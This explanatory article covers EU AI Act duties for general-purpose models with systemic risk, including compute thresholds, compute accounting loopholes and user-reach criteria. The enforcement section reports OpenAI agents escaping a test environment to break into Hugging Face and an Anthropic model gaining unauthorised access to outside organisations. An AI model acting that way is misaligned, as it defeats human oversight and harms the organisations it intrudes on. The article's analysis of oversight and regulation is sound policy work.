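# Regulating systemic risk from general-purpose AI: why the heaviest duties fall on a few large developers

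## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the companies in the supply chain

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their own products. In the 2020s, legislatures in Europe and the United States began to pass laws against the large-scale harm these models might cause. The laws place the heaviest duties on the few companies that train the largest models, and lighter duties or none on the many businesses that use those models or build on them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest. California and New York have narrower laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models.

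A tool for screening job applications can involve three companies. A developer trains a large language model, which learns from a great deal of text to interpret and produce language. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a product on it that ranks applicants. A supermarket chain buys the product and uses it to decide whom to interview.

The developer has the most control. It chooses the training data and the amount of computing power, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and can test the model before anyone else has access to it. It also holds the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, and it can withdraw the model. The software firm normally can do none of this. It writes the instructions that accompany each job application, decides which documents the model receives, adds filters and tests the finished product. Sometimes it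 can train the model further on its own examples, and if the developer has published the weights, it can change the model much more and even remove the refusals. The supermarket has little control over the technology but a great deal over its use, because it decides whether a low score ends an application or sends it to a human recruiter.

In AI policy, the developer is "upstream" and the other two companies are "downstream". The position matters because a flaw in the model's weights can turn up in every product that relies on the model, whereas a flaw in the screening tool reaches only the employers who bought it.

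### What the AI Act means by provider, model and systemic risk

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A Californian or Chinese company that offers a model in the Union is also a provider, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In the recruitment example, the developer is the provider of the model. The software firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates the model into its own system, and the supermarket is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes the provider of a new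 model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exception looked minor in 2024 but has since become disputed.

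Systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, and a risk must meet several conditions to count:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
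- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products and services that depend on it.

Capability is measured against the most advanced models, so the standard moves as those models improve. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks more loosely, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from other models with an equivalent impact.

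Help with biological weapons is a clear example of systemic risk. A new model might guide a person without laboratory training through steps that earlier models got wrong. Only the most advanced model would have this ability, the danger to public health would be plain, and any product that gives its users open access to the model may pass the ability on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among large-scale harms, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

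A harm can be serious without being a systemic risk. Apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nude images do serious harm, but image generators far less capable than the leading general-purpose models can produce such pictures. On the wording of Article 3(65), the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities, and so not systemic. (This is an application of the definition, not a ruling by the Commission.) The EU instead bans these apps outright, under a rule that began to apply on 2 December 2026. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a breach of the duties on systemic risk.

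The screening tool comes closer to posing a systemic risk. If it marks down women's applications, it infringes their rights, and threats to fundamental rights are on the Commission's list. But discrimination doesn't require a highly capable model, since a modest model or a badly designed spreadsheet can discriminate too. The Act deals with recruitment software mainly through its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which depend on a system's purpose rather than the underlying model's capabilities.

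### Two tiers of duty

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets the basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. In the example, the software firm would rely on this information to check whether the model suits recruitment at all. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works. Finally, it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the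 Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and technical information, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu edition) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development,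 release or use. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission of such a model.

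A provider can largely satisfy Article 53 by writing documentation and publishing some of it, but Article 55 requires the provider to find out whether its model is dangerous and address any dangers it finds. That takes specialist staff and secure facilities, and sometimes means delaying a release.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Article 55 is short and leaves its key terms open. It sets no figure for an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and does not define how much risk is too much. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the "small number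 of providers of the most advanced models".

A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter starts with a framework, a standing document that sets out how it will look for and measure systemic risks and what level of risk it will not accept. For each model, it then identifies the relevant risks, tests for the abilities that could cause them and compares the results with the levels set in its framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. It records its reasoning in a model report for the AI Office. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

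The Code requires developers to have external experts test very capable models, though it allows exceptions. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention external experts, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described this testing as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

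Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code. Those that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which is a less certain route. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

The weak point of the arrangement is that the provider does most of the assessing. It sets its own limits on acceptable risk, runs or commissions the tests and writes the report. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make this complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations and that the Union should build the capacity to check claims about matters such as training compute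 and evaluation results.

### Dates, fines and the first enforcement steps

Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 under Article 111(3). For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. It held technical compliance dialogues, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them, and these are still its first choice. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

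*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and it rises to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A provider can be fined without breaching Article 53 or 55, for instance for giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

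The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left these dates and fines in place but postponed other parts of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028. The Act was already designed to place the heaviest duties on large developers, and the delay temporarily increases that imbalance. In the recruitment example, the developer has enforceable duties now, while the high-risk rules will not apply to the software firm and the supermarket until December 2027.

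The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. The number of requests has since passed 30, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

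Some of them concerned real incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Union was investigating both companies. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), citing the same report, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office found these insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to Uuk, these cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the Union and what the companies have changed since. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned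 of some cases from the press. She also said it could still open investigations, which suggests that the "investigation" in the October headlines meant gathering information and was not yet a formal proceeding.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the research exception exempts testing, and four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also see a gap. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the internal market, The New Indian Express reports. Each side has some support in the text. Article 3 excludes models in development before their release, but Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development. The Commission's reading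 is easier to defend for a model already on sale than for one that no customer has used. If the Commission imposes a fine based on that reading, the Court of Justice can review the fine.

Even on the Commission's reading, Article 55 binds only providers of models with systemic risk. The software firm and the supermarket have no duties under it, and neither do most companies that train models. The law deliberately places its heaviest duties on a few companies. The case for doing so depends on whether the law's thresholds identify the models that could cause large-scale harm, and on whether the company that trained a model is best placed to prevent that harm.

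## Training compute as the threshold

The AI Act's main test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train a model. The measure relies on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its developer uses more computation to train it. How well training computation tracks danger is disputed, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Such thresholds also spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

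### Calculating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training it makes a prediction for each token (the forward pass), and the training software then works out how to adjust each of the model's parameters, or weights, to improve the prediction (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the usual approximation:

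training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the AI Act's threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR gives about the same figure for the model, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

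Parameters and data have equal weight in the formula, so a small model can need more compute than a larger one. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used eleven times as much text.

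The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, the developer should put 40 billion into the formula, and the resulting total is a fifteenth of what it would be with all 600 billion.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin matters near the threshold,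 because a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25.

### The procedure for models with systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start the main training run. Providers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they should know roughly how much compute they will use. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, because later training can push the model over it.

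The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. A company that decides in March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the model won't be finished until the summer. The company reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the number.

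The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It must show that, "exceptionally", its model does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have a reasonable case if the leading models have since moved well ahead of it.

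Safeguards do not remove a model from the class. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon stays in it even if its developer has trained it to refuse, and the refusals count only as a way of meeting the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end then, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

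Such a challenge requires an agreed way to measure capability, which the Commission had not yet specified when it issued its guidelines. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores from several general benchmarks into one measure and comparing it with that of a reference model chosen by the authority. They would update the method every six months. They also recommend measures against companies that underperform on purpose, which companies may be tempted to do because a low score brings lighter duties.

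The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act such as autonomy and access to tools. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons. If a model crossed the threshold and its provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties run from the day the model crossed it, and the Commission may fine the provider.

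Designation is meant to cover dangerous models trained with little compute, but the European Commission has to find them first, because it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it. In practice, compute is the only automatic trigger. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

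The AI Act's lower tier of duties, which covers documentation and copyright, depends on whether a model is general-purpose. To decide this, the European Commission uses a training compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and requires that the model can generate language or can produce images or video from text. It chose the figure because training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute. It had proposed a lower figure in its consultation, but several of the models behind that proposal came from academic groups and non-profits, which the Commission did not consider representative.

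The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech does not meet the definition because its abilities are too narrow, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still meets it.

California's and New York's laws on frontier developers use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that around 20 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, but none was known to have passed 10^26. A company can therefore be well within the strictest European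 tier without being covered by either state's law.

### What it costs to cross the line

One H100 chip performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations in an hour, based on the Commission's figures of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. Dividing each threshold by that number gives the chip-hours needed to reach it. The prices of $2 and $4 per chip-hour are illustrative assumptions, since actual rates vary with contract length and demand for chips.

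| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 | $0.11 million | $0.22 million | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million | $22 million | 23 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $112 million | $225 million | 234 days |

Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the training also cost more than $100 million. At about $1.80 per chip-hour, training with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million.

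The table covers only the final training run, not staff, data or the experiments a developer needs before it can risk a run of this size. At 40% utilisation instead of 50%, every figure would be a quarter higher. The developer also needs thousands of connected chips at the same time, because with 1,000 chips a 10^25 FLOP run would take nearly eight months.

A well-funded start-up or a large bank could afford $11 million or $22 million, so cost alone can't explain why so few companies cross the European threshold. Most businesses have no reason to train a model of this size when they can pay for access to one, and few could assemble a team able to do it. At 10^26 FLOP, cost excludes far more companies, because a single run costs more than $100 million and the resulting model may not sell.

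### Falling prices and the power to change the figure

The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, but the price of an operation falls. The Commission puts the speed of the A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, at about 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 18.5 million chip-hours on A100s and costs $37 million at $2 per chip-hour. On H100s at the same hourly rate, it costs $11 million. If the rate fell to $1, the H100 run would cost under $6 million.

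Developers can also save money by training with less precise numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach 10^25 FLOP for as little as half the cost. All this brings companies into the strictest tier even if their models are far behind the best. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

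The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Article 51(3) (text on ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a measure that Parliament and the Council can block, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware brings ordinary models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, whereas better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger. But the Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, which favours raising the figure as those models grow.

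Governments have pressed for an increase for more commercial reasons. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). This order is awkward because the criteria govern designation, which is the only way to apply the systemic-risk duties to a model below the threshold. By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

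### Which compute counts

The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the European threshold. Whether the model stays below it depends on what else the developer must count. Recital 111 of the Act mentions pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data), synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also list exclusions, which have caused most of the disagreement.

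**Synthetic data** is training material produced by a model. Suppose the developer had a 400-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens and included the best tenth in its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only forward passes, so this needs 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the compute for all the generated text, including what was discarded, because the developer could not have selected the best tenth without producing the rest. This raises the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

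However, the compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own data shortly before using it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest regulators might still count any that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

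**Reinforcement learning** usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Setting aside the synthetic data, suppose the 70-billion-parameter model makes 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Producing these 10 trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 4.2 × 10^24. Together with pretraining, the total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after pretraining.

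The Commission counts any computation that directly changes the model's parameters. Computation used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count too, because the attempts closely resemble private synthetic data, although the guidelines do not list them. Training a separate reward model to score the attempts does not count. If the same company trains the model further after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the total.

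**Failed runs** are harder to classify. Suppose the developer abandoned its first pretraining run after 5 × 10^24 FLOP and started again from scratch, so nothing from that run is in the final weights. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which appears to cover this case. If the developer had instead resumed from a saved copy of the model, the compute used up to that point would count.

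Casper and colleagues would also count the abandoned run, which would put this model over the threshold. They want to include all the compute a project used, because a developer could otherwise label useful, compute-heavy work as discarded. But a company's research contributes to many models, and its compute can't be divided cleanly among them. The three researchers accept that some cases will remain unclear.

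**Distillation** leaves the largest gap. A smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model and can pick up much of its ability with far less training. Suppose the developer's 70-billion-parameter model learned from a 400-billion-parameter teacher that the developer had also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission leaves this out of the student's total, whereas Casper and colleagues would include it, which would bring the total to more than four times the threshold.

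Casper and colleagues give a real example from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its V3 model became known for a training budget of $6 million, but they say that V3 had learned partly from R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model, and that the $6 million did not include the cost of training R1.

The Commission appears to have changed its mind about counting the compute used to train teacher models. Casper and colleagues praise its draft guidelines for including it, but the final version of July 2025 expressly excludes it. One case for the exclusion is that a company training a student on someone else's model often cannot know how much compute that model took, and the developer of a teacher on the European market has its own duties. The exclusion is a problem when the developer never releases the teacher. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to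 a product or service offered to others in the Union. Whether training a student counts as such a use is an open question, and a company that wanted to avoid Article 55 would have good reason to argue that it doesn't.

### Legal loopholes and proposed remedies

Distillation is one of several ways to get more capability from less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four groups of techniques and ask whether a developer could use them to stay below a legal threshold:

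- Fine-tuning can improve a model that its developer deliberately kept small. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether this compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they find a statistically significant improvement.
- Reusing an existing model to train a new one, through distillation or related methods, can save up to about 90% of the compute. They would have regulators take this saving into account, so that a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might count as if it had taken 2 × 10^25.
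- Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The estimated saving is between 20% and 76%. At the upper end, a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match one that took about 2 × 10^25 from scratch.
- Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. Giving it 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about 100 times less training. Neither the AI Act nor the executive order counted it, and Pistillo and Villalobos want both to do so.

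The Commission's later guidelines cover part of this list. The AI Act already counts fine-tuning, and a provider that builds on existing weights must add the compute used to train them to its total. But the Commission does not adjust for gains in efficiency, so a model that matches the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model with half the compute still falls below the threshold.

The proposed adjustments would be hard to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. A provider could easily dispute whether its own saving was 20% or 76%. Adjusting for inference compute is hard for a different reason, which is that users often decide how much to use on an answer long after the provider has sent its notification. The extra cost also recurs with every answer, so the technique is expensive for a service with millions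 of users but affordable for someone who needs a few very good answers, such as a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

Casper and colleagues propose remedies that depend less on such estimates. One is to add a spending threshold, so that a model falls under the law if it exceeds either the compute limit or the spending limit. Text written by specialists is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, so a developer that switches between them to avoid one limit moves closer to the other. Another remedy is to update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, for instance every three or six months.

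The rules proposed by Casper and colleagues would also exclude from the compute count any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to do less of it. The Commission excludes safety testing, but refusal training seems to count because it changes the model's parameters. A company might describe ordinary improvements as safety work to get the exemption, so Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check.

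They would put that justification in an itemised report listing each activity, the compute it used and the reason for any exclusion. In Europe, the provider's notification needs to give only the total compute and how the provider estimated it. The provider must also document its assumptions, but if it decides its model falls below 10^25 FLOP, it sends no notification, and the Commission sees the calculation only if it asks.

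## User numbers as the threshold

A model's training compute doesn't indicate how many people will use it. A developer can offer a very large model to a few dozen customers, or put a much smaller one into an app on millions of phones. EU documents call the number of people or businesses that use a model its reach, and some of the harms that legislators worry about depend more on reach than on capability.

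### Why a small bias matters at scale

Suppose a chatbot's answers lean slightly against a proposed tax, and one in a thousand users changes their mind as a result. That is 20 people if the chatbot has 20,000 users, but 20,000 people if it has 20 million, all moved in the same direction, which could matter in a close vote. This doesn't require the chatbot to be especially capable or anyone to misuse it.

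Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) set out this theory of harm in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They consider only risks that arise when many people use a particular model and would be absent if few did. Besides political bias, their examples include a model that reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes and one that treats American customs as the norm. They exclude the effects of AI in general, such as labour market disruption, and the dangers of using a model in a critical setting such as a hospital.

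Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", whereas a highly capable model might help someone make a biological weapon. But experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, while popular models already have a great many users, so they think harm from reach is almost certainly happening now. They infer this from the number of users. The study doesn't measure how far any model has changed anyone's opinions, and a real bias might persuade far fewer than one in a thousand people.

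### How reach enters the AI Act

The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, give reach a prominent place. *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists false or discriminatory content and harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks, and it describes systemic risk as increasing with both capabilities and reach. Under Recital 111, which Röttger and colleagues quote, a model presents systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

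The Act's only figure for user numbers is in Annex XIII. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it must consider whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. It presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no figure.

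Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold, an average of 370 in each member state. It may be even easier to meet than that suggests, because the Annex refers to businesses to which the model "has been made available", which could include those that never use it. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock let customers choose among models from several developers. If a platform has 10,000 business customers in the Union, every model it offers might meet the threshold, even one that hardly any of them choose.

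Unlike the compute threshold, this presumption doesn't classify a model automatically. A model with 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, and under activeMind.legal's *Article 51* it joins the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designates it. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone when it reaches 10,000 business users.

The Commission could also have trouble defending a designation based on reach alone. Under recital 111, a model of middling ability with 30 million users and a political slant could be designated for its reach. But a political slant doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), because it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's own guidelines, in the copy hosted by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't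 override its articles, so a provider challenging its designation would probably start with the definition.

The Commission could reply that Article 51, which is binding, mentions impact as well as capabilities, and that the user numbers in Annex XIII would be pointless if they could never affect the outcome. Its FAQ also uses the phrase "capabilities or impact". This argument is strongest for a model slightly less capable than the leading ones, where a large number of users could settle a borderline case, but the definition is a serious obstacle for a weak model with a huge audience.

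The European Commission's *Recital 111* offers a possible middle course by allowing thresholds for high-impact capabilities to reflect the number of users a model may affect. For example, the Commission could lower the compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for models with more than ten million users.

Classification would help only if the resulting duties reduced the harm. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does not reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice and found that the four risks it singled out all came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination and harm to democratic processes were on a secondary list. They still thought most of the duties were general enough to be useful, because a provider could include tests for bias in its model report.

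### Measuring a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who asks a chatbot a question but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting such readers would put every internet user within reach of the major models.

The definition leaves out some of the people a model can harm. In the recruitment example, 20 recruiters at the supermarket chain might use the screening tool to rank 50,000 applicants. Only the recruiters would count as users, although any bias in the model would harm the applicants.

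For a chat interface, the company that runs it would count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a specific model each month. The minimum should be above one, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. If the interface doesn't require registration, the company would count IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Counting addresses is less accurate because one person may use several.

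Companies also sell access through programming interfaces, or APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to the model. Here the seller would count the customers who make more than the minimum number of requests. It should not count access keys or total requests, because one customer can create many keys and send millions of requests.

An API customer may have many users of its own. Suppose a developer has 600,000 monthly users of its own chatbot in the Union and 8,000 API customers. One customer is a language-learning company whose app sends questions from a million users to the model through a single account. The developer counts those million learners as one user, for a total of 608,000. If the threshold were a million users, the model would seem well below it. It would also fall short of the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII.

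The study solves this by having the language-learning company report its users too. The authority then adds the two reports to get 1,608,000. This total counts people twice if they use both products. If 400,000 people do, only about 1.2 million individuals use the model, and the total is a third too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That is plausible for a model with one dominant product, but less so for one used in several popular apps.

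They reject substitute measures that would spare companies from reporting user numbers. Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face, but a single download may serve nobody or a million people. Download counts also can't show how many users are in the Union or whether the number of users has fallen, and they don't exist for models whose developers keep the weights private. Search volumes and social media mentions have similar faults, and mentions are easy to manipulate.

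Surveys also fail because the AI Act regulates models, and few people know which version of which model they are using, even if they know that they use ChatGPT. The authority would also need a large sample in every member state, perhaps every month.

### The proposed reporting scheme

The proposal from Röttger and colleagues has two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report. It is based on the number of users a company serves across all its general-purpose models, because a company with few employees and little revenue can still have many users. A company above this threshold would send the authority a monthly file listing each model's registered users, unregistered users and API customers, until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

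The authority would then add up each model's users across all companies and compare the total with the second threshold. Above that threshold, reach would count as a factor in the model's systemic risk. Other factors, such as capability, would still matter.

Nobody can set these thresholds well yet, because there is little public information on how many people use each model, and even less on users in the Union. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies and models to have most of the users. They suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of companies, and a second threshold in the millions. The authority would start collecting reports several months before setting the thresholds, so that it had data to base them on.

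The authority could adjust the reporting threshold until the reports covered, say, 90% of all users. But it would have to estimate how many users the smallest companies have, since those companies wouldn't report. If the threshold were 5,000 users and 500 small apps with 4,000 users each relied on the same model, two million users would be missing from the total.

The scheme would also extend regulation to downstream companies. The study uses "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, so the language-learning company would have to report even though it didn't train a model. The heavier duties would still fall on the model's provider as the AI Act defines the term. Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the Act allows the authority to demand such reports.

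### The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users

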